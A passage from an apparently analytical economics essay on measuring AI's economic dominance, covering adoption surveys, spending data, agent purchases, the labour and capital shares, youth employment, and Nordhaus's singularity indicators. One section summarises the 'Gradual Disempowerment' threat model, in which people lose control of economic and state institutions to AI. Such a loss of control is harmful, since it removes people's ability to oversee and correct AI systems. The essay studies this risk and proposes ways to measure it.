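Other sources report much higher adoption. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 56.8 percent of businesses in Ramp's data paid for AI in October 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69 percent of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. A survey by the consulting firm McKinsey produced a figure of nearly nine in ten, according to *AI adoption in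 2026* (Benaich, 2026).

These sources cover different kinds of firms. The Census Bureau's sample represents American businesses with employees, most of which are small. Ramp covers its own customers, and 36 percent of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. But firm size can't explain the whole gap. Even among firms with at least 250 employees, the Census figure averaged only 41 percent in the surveys up to early October 2026.

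They also define use differently. Ramp counts a firm if it paid for an AI product during the month, even if nobody used it. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that Ramp's data miss free tools and AI features inside other software. Those omissions understate AI use among Ramp's customers, so its higher rate must have other causes, such as customers who aren't typical of firms in general or subscriptions that go unused.

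The person who answers a survey for a business may not know whether its staff use AI. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, while the business itself used it in 18 percent. Some firms had not adopted AI but had workers who used it, and others had adopted it but had no workers who used it for their tasks. In health care and social assistance, 27.6 percent of businesses answered yes to the Bureau's question in early October, 63.0 percent answered no, and about 9 percent gave neither answer.

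The Census figure is the best one for the United States as a whole because its sample is representative. Ramp's data are more useful for tracking what firms spend, which a yes-or-no question can't measure.

### Why full adoption would not mean dominance

Every firm in a country could use AI while AI did very little of the country's work. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If every worker did the same in a 40-hour week, adoption would be 100 percent, but they would use AI for less than 4 percent of their working time.

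An adoption rate counts each firm that buys AI once, regardless of how much it spends, and Ramp's data show that spending varies widely. In October 2026, the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI, while the median among the top 1 percent of spenders was $10,200. For an employee who costs $6,000 a month, the first figure is less than 0.3 percent of that cost. The second is equivalent to an additional salary of about $122,000 a year for each employee.

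The heaviest spenders may be the firms that use AI in most of their work, but we can't confirm this from spending alone. Engineering teams account for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department, so a firm with a high bill may use AI intensively for code and hardly at all for anything else. Kharazian finds that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive in these data, and that most of those businesses are technology, finance and technical services companies. Carollo and colleagues conclude that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all.

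AI adoption has had little visible effect on most firms so far. In the Census supplement, 95.7 percent reported that AI had not changed their employment over the previous six months, while 2.3 percent reported an increase and 2.0 percent a decrease. Nine in ten executives in the four-country survey reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. They expect larger but still modest effects over the next three, with productivity rising by 1.4 percent and employment falling by 0.7 percent.

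How a firm uses AI seems to matter more than whether it does. Bonney and colleagues found that employment tended to fall in firms that built AI into their business functions and invested in changing their operations. After accounting for these factors, they found no such association for workers' use of AI in their own tasks. This is a correlation, and firms that were already shrinking might have been more willing to reorganise. But it suggests that even a perfectly accurate adoption rate would miss the changes most relevant to dominance.

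A low adoption rate doesn't rule out dominance either. An AI-run retailer that took half of a country's sales would count as only one firm, and the rate might even fall as its competitors closed.

### Firms whose products depend on AI

Some firms, such as those that sell coding assistants or image generators, could not exist in their present form without AI. *Introducing the Stripe AI Index* (Tedeschi, 2026) tracks payments made through Stripe, a payments company, to nearly 20,000 such firms. These payments rose by 103 percent in the year to 8 November 2026, compared with 33 percent for subscription software firms that don't sell AI. Growth at the median AI firm was 41 percent, so larger ones appear to be growing faster.

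The index measures growth and doesn't show AI's share of the economy's sales. It also caps each business at 5 percent of the total, which keeps a few very large companies from determining the result but means the index can't be used to add up the industry's revenue. The value added by developing and running AI, about 0.8 percent of US GDP in 2025, is a better measure of the industry's size.

The index generally excludes conventional businesses that add AI to their products. A bank that used AI to handle every loan application could still be left out. The index does count every payment to a qualifying start-up, even for work its staff did by hand. Separating firms this way will become less useful as older firms rebuild their products around AI.

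### Firms that AI runs

There are no reliable figures on how many firms AI runs with few or no staff. The Census survey can't provide them because it leaves out businesses without employees.

There have been only a few experiments with AI running businesses. The start-up Skyfall AI bought three businesses and had its system, Steve-001, run them. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that monthly revenue at one had grown by 127.7 percent, while revenue at another was still 3 percent below its level at the time of purchase. Three businesses are too few for any general conclusion, particularly since Skyfall AI, which developed the system, chose them. Revenue can also rise because a new owner spends more on advertising or cuts prices, so these figures don't show whether AI ran the businesses well.

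Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, uses Ramp's data to test indirectly whether AI agents work without human direction. People mostly work Monday to Friday, but such agents could run all week, in which case each day would account for about 14 percent of AI use. Sunday's share of businesses' AI use fell from 9.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5 percent share of card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

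This is good evidence against a large hidden population of businesses that AI runs around the clock, at least among Ramp's customers, but it is a rough measure of autonomy. If we assume that autonomous use is the same every day and that all other use follows card transactions, the Sunday figures imply that autonomous use fell from about 42 percent of the total to zero within a year, which is hard to believe when agents were improving so quickly. More likely, weekday use by office staff grew, making weekend use a smaller share of the total. Some autonomous use would also vary by day, because an agent that answers customers would be busiest when they are active.

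### Purchases by AI agents

AI's share is clearer in shopping, because each order leaves a record. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that AI agents placed about one in 6,150 orders on Black Friday 2026, or less than 0.02 percent, although more than half of shoppers used AI to help them choose.

Forter, which screens online orders for fraud, counts an order as an agent's if a system such as Meta's Muse or ChatGPT completes every step from finding the product to paying. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that the number of such orders from 26 to 30 November was 197 times that of the previous year's peak season. These orders averaged $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases.

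Both results can be true, because growth started from almost nothing. If the two sources describe similar shops, agents' share of sales was still below 0.04 percent, even allowing for their larger orders. Another 197-fold increase would take their share of orders to about 3 percent. That can't be counted on within a year, but it would make a negligible share noticeable, so the growth rate is worth tracking along with the share.

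These figures cover consumers. Comparable data don't appear to exist for what agents buy for companies, which could give them far larger budgets for supplies, advertising or computing.

### Who decides and who owns

Control over purchases is hard to measure because whoever places an order may not have chosen the product. If someone asks a chatbot for the best vacuum cleaner and buys the first suggestion, AI has made most of the choice, but the order doesn't count as an agent's purchase because the person placed it. An order does count when someone tells an agent to reorder their usual coffee, even though the agent has almost nothing to decide.

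*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, gives a reason to treat control as the most important sense of dominance. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can replace people in these roles, the institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Competition pushes firms and states to hand more decisions to AI, since those that refuse fall behind. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, and every step can look sensible to whoever takes it.

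Changes in one area can weaken people's influence in another. For example, a government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies depends less on its citizens' work, and those companies can use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Kulveit and co-authors therefore doubt that people could rely on the state to correct what happens in the economy.

One objection is that people can delegate decisions without losing control. Millions of people let fund managers invest their pensions and can still move the money. Owners could likewise dismiss an AI manager that served them badly, and voters could change the rules that govern it. The argument that people lose control is strongest where they can't do this in practice, because nobody left in the firm understands the work or because returning it to people would bankrupt the firm. A useful measure of control would therefore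 show both who makes a decision now and how easily people could take it back.

Kulveit and co-authors suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and how much money AI spends without supervision. No country publishes either figure. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) also distinguishes using AI from delegating economic decisions to it, and notes that harmonised data on delegated tasks and human overrides are not yet available globally.

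Weighting decisions by the amount spent would solve part of the counting problem. Suppose a company's AI places 10,000 orders for office supplies at $20 each, while its directors approve one factory for $50 million. AI makes more than 99.9 percent of the decisions but controls 0.4 percent of the spending. Companies already record who authorised each payment, so they could calculate AI's share of spending if they also recorded whether a person reviewed each payment.

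However, human approval may be a formality. If managers accept 99 percent of an AI's recommendations, the recommendations may be very good, or the managers may have stopped checking them. Companies could test this by adding deliberately bad recommendations and counting how many the managers reject.

Ownership is easier to define. The law doesn't treat AI systems as owners, so their share of wealth is zero and would stay zero even if AI managed every company. The assets of the people who own AI companies can be valued, but a large total would show that those people were dominant, not that AI was making the decisions. Ownership could be widely spread in an economy with no human managers, or concentrated in a few people who personally approve every important decision.

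### The $100 billion definition of AGI

Profit is much easier to audit than control, and for a time it reportedly served as a legal definition of AGI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to commercialise its "pre-AGI" technologies, but it would lose its commercial rights if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison argues in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) that the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter was too vague to determine when OpenAI had achieved it.

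In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. According to documents OpenAI had given investors, AGI would count as achieved only once OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

This sum is a total, with no time limit in the reported wording. Spread over ten years, it comes to $10 billion a year, about 0.03 percent of current US GDP. Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft each earn more than $100 billion a year, and that is not generally considered evidence that any of them dominates the economy. The number was based on what investors were owed, so there was no reason to expect it to mark a turning point in AI's abilities or economic role.

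The reported wording also refers to an ability to generate profits, which accountants can't audit until the profits arrive. The companies had reason to disagree about a profit forecast, because OpenAI would have gained from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The announcement changed who would confirm AGI but included no new definition, though people sometimes describe the panel as replacing the $100 billion definition. In February 2026 the companies stated that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, again without saying what the definition was.

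An amendment of 27 April 2026 made the question irrelevant. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a capped share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports its removal. The panel's power to end Microsoft's rights therefore lasted about six months.

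### The Windfall Clause and the limits of profit

A profit threshold can also be relative to the size of the economy. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. It sets the threshold for such profits as a share of gross world product, the total output of all countries, and uses 1 percent as an example.

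World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so 1 percent is about $1.2 trillion. No company has ever earned close to that much in a year. Because the threshold is a share, it rises with inflation and growth, while a fixed sum of $100 billion gets easier to reach every year. The threshold also applies to a single year, so earnings from several years can't be added together to reach it.

A company that passed the threshold would receive an extraordinary share of the world's income, regardless of what its technology could do. But even if no company passed it, AI companies could together earn a large share, because the threshold applies to each company separately. For example, ten AI companies could each earn 0.9 percent of world output, 9 percent in total, without owing anything.

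Profit also depends heavily on competition. Suppose people do some kind of office work for $100 billion a year, and AI can do all of it at a cost of $10 billion. A company with no competitors might charge $90 billion and make a profit of $80 billion. If several companies offered equally good AI, they might drive the price down to $11 billion and share a profit of $1 billion, while customers would save $89 billion. AI does the same work in both cases, but its makers earn 80 times as much profit without competition.

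Competition of this kind may already be lowering prices. Kharazian reports that the average price businesses paid per million tokens fell by 21 percent in a month, and expects new entrants to push prices down faster. An AI company can also report a loss because it spends everything on training the next model, while its chip suppliers report large profits.

Some of the gains appear as profits at the companies that use AI, where they are harder to identify. Benaich reports that 37 percent of respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said AI had some positive effect on their organisation's operating earnings. These are managers' judgements, and nobody observed what the organisations would have earned without AI. If all their competitors adopted the same tools and cut prices, the gain in earnings could disappear even though every company had come to depend on AI.

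## How income divides between workers and owners of capital

Many economists would look first at the labour share, the fraction of income that goes to workers. It doesn't depend on which firm earns AI's profits, so it avoids the difficulty of adding them up firm by firm. If machines did nearly all the work, nearly all income would go to their owners, and the labour share would fall towards zero. For this reason, the capital share, the fraction of income that goes to owners of capital, is one of 12 indicators in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which researchers use to look for an AI-driven transformation.

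The reasoning works less well in reverse, because the labour share can fall for many reasons besides automation and can stay high in an economy where people do very little work.

### Why the published figures differ

Economic models often start from a US labour share of about 60 percent, but the figures in recent headlines are much lower.

| Measure | What counts as labour income | Compared with | Share |
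|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional figure in models | Pay, benefits and part of self-employed income | National income | about 60% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, third quarter of 2026 | Pay, benefits and part of self-employed income | Output of businesses other than farms | 52.7% |
| Employee compensation, third quarter of 2026 | Employees' pay and benefits | Gross domestic income | 49.6% |
| Wages and salaries, 2026 | Employees' pay without benefits | GDP | 41.2% |

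The second figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It is the lowest since the series began in 1947, just below the 52.8 percent for the second quarter that was widely reported in September. It excludes farms, government, non-profit organisations and households, so it is not a share of GDP, though news reports often call it one. Including government would raise the figure, because statisticians value most government services at cost, which is largely pay. Housing would lower it, because rent is mostly income from capital.

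The third figure covers the whole economy, since gross domestic income measures the same total as GDP by adding up incomes. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which employees receive less than half of that total. In 1929 they received 49.5 percent, according to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income*.

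Self-employment explains part of the difference between these measures. Suppose a self-employed roofer earns $80,000 a year, partly from work and partly from owning a truck and tools. The employee measure counts none of this as labour income. The Bureau of Labor Statistics instead assumes that self-employed people earn the same hourly pay as employees. If the roofer works 2,000 hours and employees earn $30 an hour, the Bureau counts $60,000 as labour income and $20,000 as capital income.

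Workers' share of income also depends on whether the cost of replacing worn-out equipment is subtracted first. Suppose an industry produces $100, pays its workers $53 and needs $15 to replace equipment. Workers receive 53 percent of the total but 62 percent of what remains after the replacement. Official figures normally use the total. Chips become obsolete within years, while office buildings last for decades, so as AI spreads, more of the income counted as capital's would go to replacing equipment. The official figures could therefore exaggerate the gains to owners.

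The measured labour share also depends on whether statisticians treat spending on software and research as a running cost or an investment. Suppose a firm sells $90 of services, buys nothing from other firms and pays its staff $60, including $10 to programmers writing software for the firm's own use. If statisticians treat the software as a running cost, value added is $90 and the labour share is 67 percent. If they treat it as a $10 investment, as US statisticians now do, value added is $100 and the labour share is 60 percent, although pay is the same.

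Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, argues that people read too much into these statistics. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries grew by 68 percent, while taxes on production and imports, which go to the government, grew by 87 percent. This is a fair objection, because a new tariff can lower the labour share without making any shareholder richer. Long also notes that dividends and interest grew by only 52 percent, while companies' retained profits grew by 168 percent. I find this less convincing, since retained profits still belong to the shareholders.

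Small changes in any of these series deserve little attention. In June, Scheid (2026) reported the Bureau's figure for the first quarter of 2026 as 54.1 percent, and the Bureau later revised it to 53.7 percent. The fall from 52.8 to 52.7 percent is smaller than that revision.

### A decline that began before generative AI

The Bureau's labour share peaked at 66.2 percent at the end of 1960, according to Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. It was still 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*, but has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. So at least 7 of the 11 percentage points that workers have lost since 2000 were lost long before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

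Economists disagree about the causes. GDN Online mentions weaker unions and globalisation, which moved relatively well-paid work abroad. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) adds automation and changes in how businesses record income. For example, a doctor who owns a practice may be able to take the same earnings as salary or profit, but only salary counts as labour income.

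*Capital versus Labor Share of Income* (2026) quotes work by the economist Loukas Karabarbounis, who documents declines in labour's share of income in other countries as well as the United States. This counts against explanations that apply only to America, such as its labour laws. The possible causes he considers are changes in technology and in the markets for products, labour and capital, and several of these could have acted together.

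Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says ordinary automation, capital spending and restrained hiring after the pandemic produced the recent productivity gains behind the decline in workers' share of income. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* that Daco thinks AI has so far only concentrated the gains further among a few firms. Scheid attributes more of the rise in productivity to AI adoption.

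The labour share alone can't show whether AI caused a fall in workers' share of income, because it falls whenever output per hour grows faster than real pay per hour. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose 2.4 percent, while hourly pay rose only 0.7 percent more than consumer prices. That gap would lower a labour share of 53.8 percent, the figure Fortune (2026) gave for the third quarter of 2025, to about 52.9 percent. The fall would be the same whether AI had raised productivity, inflation had eroded pay, or employers had gained bargaining power.

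Estimates of how much work AI does suggest an upper limit on its direct effect on the labour share. If AI performed 4 percent of labour task instances in mid-2026 and half of that was automation, it did 2 percent of labour's work. At a labour share of 60 percent, people would previously have earned about 1.2 percent of national income for that work. AI could therefore account for a noticeable part of the labour share's decline in the past year or two, but not for most of the 11-point decline since 2000. This calculation leaves out indirect effects, such as higher profits for chip designers during the data-centre boom, which would lower the labour share even if AI did no work.

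### Earning most of the income for little work

In a hypothetical economy, machines do everything except care for the sick. People work 10 hours a week, all of it in care, and use no equipment. Machine-made goods are so cheap that households spend only $10 of every $100 on them and the other $90 on care. The labour share of income is therefore 90 percent, even though machines do almost all the work.

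Now suppose carers cut their week to 5 hours while machines produce as much as before. If the elasticity of substitution between care and goods is 0.5, halving the supply of care makes it four times as expensive relative to goods. Households then spend $18 on care for every $1 they spend on goods, up from $9, and the labour share rises from 90 to 95 percent even though people work less. At an elasticity of 2, the same cut in hours would lower the labour share to 86 percent.

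Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, gives care, oversight and judgement as examples of work that could stay economically important in this way. An economy could therefore have a high labour share even if machines do most of the work, though a high share would suggest that people still do something valuable that machines can't do or that buyers don't want from machines.

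*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which capital's share of income approaches 100 percent in the long run, whether or not buyers substitute easily between tasks. If substitution is difficult, the remaining human work becomes more valuable, but the automation of new tasks outweighs this effect. If substitution is easy, the range of automated tasks shrinks, but growth in capital raises capital's share by more than enough to compensate.

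Most estimates put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1, according to *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*. Returns on capital therefore fell quickly as societies accumulated more of it, which kept its share of income from rising without limit. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that AI changes this by making capital a much closer substitute for labour. Past estimates are weak evidence against this argument, because earlier machines usually needed people to operate them.

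### The network-adjusted capital share

An industry can pay few workers directly because its suppliers employ the rest. The network-adjusted capital share corrects for this by tracing each dollar that buyers spend on a good through the whole supply chain and adding up what goes to owners of capital.

Suppose an electronics firm spends 40 cents of each dollar of sales on parts. The other 60 cents is its value added, half of which goes to workers and half to owners of capital. The parts maker buys nothing from other firms, so all 40 cents it receives is value added, 30 percent of which goes to owners of capital.

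| Where the dollar goes | Workers | Owners of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Electronics firm, 60 cents | 30 cents | 30 cents |
| Parts maker, 40 cents | 28 cents | 12 cents |
| Total | 58 cents | 42 cents |

Capital receives 50 percent of the electronics firm's value added but only 42 percent of each dollar that customers spend on electronics, because making the parts takes more labour.

Supply chains usually contain loops. Suppose the parts maker also spends 25 cents of each dollar on electronics, which leaves 75 cents of value added, and capital still receives 30 percent of that. If e and p are capital's shares of a dollar spent on electronics and on parts, then

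e = 0.30 + 0.40p

p = 0.225 + 0.25e.

Solving the two equations gives e = 0.43, slightly more than before. Economists can use input-output tables to solve the same kind of equations for hundreds of industries at once. *AI industrial takeoff* uses these tables to estimate growth rates for a fully automated economy.

If the electronics firm in the simpler example replaced all its workers with machines, capital would receive the firm's entire 60 cents. But workers at the parts maker would still receive 28 cents, so capital's network-adjusted share would be 72 percent.

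At 100 percent, nobody in the supply chain would earn wages, whether in the factory, the mine or the power station. The Stanford lab describes this as a full self-replication loop, in which machines produce everything needed to make more machines. For a full loop, the industries that make the electronics industry's machines would also have to reach 100 percent. Standard input-output tables count the parts and materials an industry uses up but treat its machines as capital, so electronics could reach 100 percent while people were still building its machines.

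The lab tracks this measure for electronics, as well as the highest value in any industry. Neither had risen as of July 2026. The measure is more specific than the economy-wide capital share because a self-replicating group of industries could appear while most people still worked elsewhere. But a value can be high for reasons other than AI, as in renting out buildings, which has always taken few workers.

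Samuels and Senel (2026), economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, developed a similar method in *A Value Chain Approach to Measuring the U.S. Production Structure*. They divide value added between two kinds of labour, with and without a college degree, and five kinds of capital, including software and computing equipment. They find that farms use no research capital directly but rely on chemicals that require a lot of it. The share of spending that goes to workers without degrees is also falling in every major category, while the share going to software and research capital is rising.

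Samuels and Senel can trace American value added back to workers and capital, but they count imports as a single foreign contribution, which limits what their method can show about AI. When a data centre buys chips from Taiwan, they can't tell how much of the price pays Taiwanese engineers and how much goes to factory owners. Their accounts also assume that firms earn no profit beyond the normal return on capital, so monopoly profits appear as capital income, and a chip designer could raise the measured capital share by charging more.

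### Employment, hours and pay

Employment statistics measure people's work more directly than income shares do. In the third quarter of 2026, hours worked at US nonfarm businesses were 0.2 percent higher than a year earlier, while output was 2.6 percent higher. Output per hour has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, close to the 2.2 percent average since 1947. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, we would expect total hours to fall unless those people found other work.

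Labour force participation is a slower and less specific measure. It also falls when the population ages, and it doesn't change when people move to worse jobs. If AI displaces an accountant who then drives a delivery van for the same number of hours, neither participation nor total hours worked will change.

More detailed data show a possible effect on young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of American workers through June 2026. They find no evidence of widespread job displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

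The 19 percent gap is measured against less exposed peers, so it can be larger than the share of these workers who lost their jobs. If employment in both groups started at 100 and grew to 110 among the less exposed, it would now be about 89 in the exposed group, a fall of 11 percent. Part of the gap would be jobs that employers never created.

The gap has widened steadily since Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported it in August 2025. The November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* put it at 16 percent after accounting for changes that affected whole firms. It was concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than helping people do it, and remained when the researchers excluded technology firms. Both findings are consistent with AI replacing junior staff.

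The pattern weakens, however, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, and it is weaker in national surveys than in the ADP records. Some of the differences also began before generative AI. The researchers call their findings early descriptive indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. Equitable Growth's *What impact is artificial intelligence having on the U.S. labor market* cites other work suggesting that unemployment among recent graduates was already rising before language models reached workplaces. Tariffs, inflation and immigration enforcement may also have weakened hiring.

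I think this is the best available evidence that AI is affecting employment, but it concerns a small group. If young people in exposed occupations made up 3 percent of the workforce, a 19 percent gap would amount to about 0.6 percent of total employment, and to an even smaller share of total pay because young workers earn less than average. The change would therefore hardly show in the labour share.

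Pay in occupations exposed to AI may respond later than employment. In the November 2025 data, employers adjusted mainly by changing how many people they employed, not how much they paid them. Average pay can rise if the jobs lost are lower-paid ones. Suppose an occupation has 80 senior workers earning $100,000 and 20 junior workers earning $50,000, for an average of $90,000. If firms stop replacing juniors who leave and only 10 remain, the average rises to about $94,000 without anyone getting a raise. Researchers therefore need to compare pay among workers with similar experience. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* already separates employment trends by experience and exposure to AI.

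### When a smaller share is worth more

A falling labour share doesn't necessarily make workers poorer. Tabarrok (2026), in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, compares an economy growing at 2 percent a year, where workers receive 60 percent of GDP, with the same economy growing faster because of AI. At 5 percent growth, GDP after ten years is

(1.05 ÷ 1.02)^10 = 1.34

times what it would have been without AI. Dividing 60 percent by 1.34 gives about 45 percent, so the labour share could fall that far and workers as a group would still earn as much as on the 2 percent path. At 10 percent growth, it could fall to 28 percent. At 3.5 percent, the median economist's forecast for 2050 in the rapid scenario of Karger and colleagues, it could fall only to about 52 percent in ten years.

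At 5 percent growth, workers can lose about a quarter of their share over ten years without losing income, whatever share they start with. A starting share of 52.7 percent, for example, could fall to about 39 percent.

Tabarrok then considers three views of AI and calculates how much the government would have to transfer to workers after ten years to keep their total income on the 2 percent path.

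| View of AI | Growth per year | Labour share after ten years | Transfer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI displaces few workers but adds little to growth | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% of GDP |
| AI also creates new work for people | 4.1% | 51.4% | None |
| AI displaces most labour and growth is very fast | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% of GDP |

In the last case, owners of capital receive more than three quarters of income, so capital dominates by that measure. Yet the transfer is only about twice as large as in the first case, where the labour share barely falls. Tabarrok suggests the government could provide much of the transfer by replacing payroll taxes, which are about 6 percent of GDP, with a broad tax on consumption.

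The result depends on growth and displacement happening at the same time. If the labour share fell to 22.9 percent while growth was only 2.1 percent, the necessary transfer would be about 36 percent of GDP. The calculation also treats workers as one group, so the gains of a few highly paid specialists could offset the losses of millions of people who lost their jobs. Tabarrok acknowledges that workers in some occupations could suffer large losses even if workers as a whole did not.

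### Whether AI could pay for a broad transfer

Nayebi proposes a threshold that AI passes once public revenue from AI income could fund a payment to everyone, such as a universal basic income. The benchmark is a transfer of 11 percent of GDP, or about $12,000 a year for each American adult. Nayebi doesn't claim that governments should pay it.

In the model, AI can automate 42 percent of tasks and becomes more productive at them, but never becomes able to do the others. Running AI and complying with regulations use up 60 percent of the income, and the government captures 14.5 percent of the rest, based on the effective US corporate income tax rate. Nayebi calculates that AI would have to be about 5.6 times as productive at the automatable tasks as automation is today. If the government captured a third of the income left after costs, 3.2 times would be enough.

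The same assumptions imply very large amounts of income, even though these multiples sound achievable. At current tax rates, the government would receive 14.5 percent of 40 cents, or about 6 cents, from each dollar of automation income. The income needed to fund the transfer is the size of the transfer divided by this revenue per dollar.

| Transfer | Government's share after costs | Productivity multiple in Nayebi's model | Income from automation needed |
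|---|---|---|---|
| 11% of GDP | 14.5% | 5.6 | 190% of GDP |
| 11% of GDP | 33% | 3.2 | 83% of GDP |
| 5% of GDP | 14.5% | 3.3 | 86% of GDP |
| 5% of GDP | 33% | 1.9 | 38% of GDP |

The first row is impossible because it would make one part of national income larger than the whole. With these costs and tax rates, no improvement in AI could fund the full transfer, so the multiple of 5.6 can't serve as a threshold. Even in the last row, automation would have to earn nearly as much as all capital does today. Lower running costs would make the transfer easier to fund, and Nayebi considers the 60 percent figure highly uncertain.

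Competition reduces AI companies' profits, so it would leave the government less to tax, even if customers were better off. Nayebi stresses that this is a result about public revenue, not an argument for monopoly.

Another problem with defining economic dominance by this threshold is that the result depends on tax policy as well as AI. Two countries could use the same AI for the same work, yet only the one with higher taxes or a public stake in AI companies might meet the threshold.

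## Judging whether a threshold has been crossed

Growth, employment and income shares all change for reasons unrelated to AI, so a threshold is of little use without a way to tell a lasting change from an ordinary fluctuation. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Yale economist William Nordhaus asked whether progress in computing and AI would cross a boundary after which economic growth kept accelerating, which he called an economic singularity. He proposed six signs that it was approaching and tentatively concluded that it was not near.

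### Nordhaus's six indicators

A draft of Nordhaus (2017) defined the singularity as the time when the economy grows by more than 20 percent a year. Whether it can happen depends on how readily firms can substitute information capital, such as computers and software, for labour and other inputs. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, people and materials continue to limit growth. If it is above 1, production shifts towards the input that improves fastest, and growth accelerates without limit because information capital can also produce more information capital.

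Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant workforce, capital that improves by 10 percent a year and an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.25. Growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Capital ends up with almost all the income, yet wages are rising by 200 percent a year by year 80, because total income grows faster than labour's share of it shrinks.

If the real economy were on such a path, each of the six indicators should be rising or already high.

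| Indicator | Why it should rise | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1, scarce labour no longer limits output | Close to 1, and possibly on either side of it | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | The fastest-improving input does more of the work | A peak in the 1950s, then 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Machines earn what workers used to earn | A rise of almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
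| Capital relative to output | Information capital multiplies faster than output | A slow fall since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Firms invest in what improves fastest | A rise, though not for computers in the latest years | Positive |
| Productivity growth that the accounts miss | Statisticians may understate improvements in technology | No broad rise in industries that use the technology | Negative |

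The last test addresses a claim by some people in Silicon Valley that productivity was soaring but official statistics missed it. If statisticians had understated how much better computers were getting, the industries that bought them would have seemed to produce more without using more inputs, so their measured total factor productivity would have accelerated. Nordhaus found no general acceleration.

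For the two positive tests, Nordhaus extended the trends to see when they would reach the levels at which growth takes off in the simulation. Simulated growth passes 20 percent when capital's share of income passes 80 percent. At the recent rate of increase, capital's actual share would reach 80 percent in about 2100, give or take 20 years. By the same method, information capital's share of all capital would take more than a century to become large enough.

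Neither estimate deserves much confidence, because a straight line predicts acceleration poorly. In Nordhaus's own simulation the growth curve bends upwards, so a line through its early decades would put the singularity much too late. The elasticity of substitution is the most important indicator but also the least informative, since Nordhaus writes that on it "the data speak softly if at all".

### What Stanford kept, dropped and added

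The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Transformation Tracker builds on Nordhaus's list. It keeps productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. The lab dropped the elasticity of substitution because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain. It also dropped the productivity growth that official accounts miss, because no source records it regularly. The lab plans to add a version that uses GDP-B, which measures what free products are worth to people.

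The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because it might rise or fall. Nordhaus expects it to rise. The lab agrees that some kinds of capital may multiply before automation raises output much, but it expects each unit of capital to eventually produce more, which would lower the ratio.

Part of this disagreement is about how to count machines. Suppose 200 machines produce 100 units of output a year, a ratio of 2 machines per unit. Engineers then double what each machine can do, so output rises to 200. The ratio falls to 1 if we still count 200 machines, but stays at 2 if we adjust for quality and count them as 400 of the old kind. Nordhaus means the adjusted count. Adjusting AI chips for quality is so uncertain that the lab was probably right to leave the ratio out.

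The tracker adds growth in output, labour productivity, energy use and electricity generation, along with the ten-year real interest rate. It also adds the network-adjusted capital share for electronics and for whichever industry has the highest value. This share is the part of each dollar spent on a good that goes to owners of capital across the whole supply chain. Three series on information capital bring the total to 12.

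### How the tracker grades each indicator

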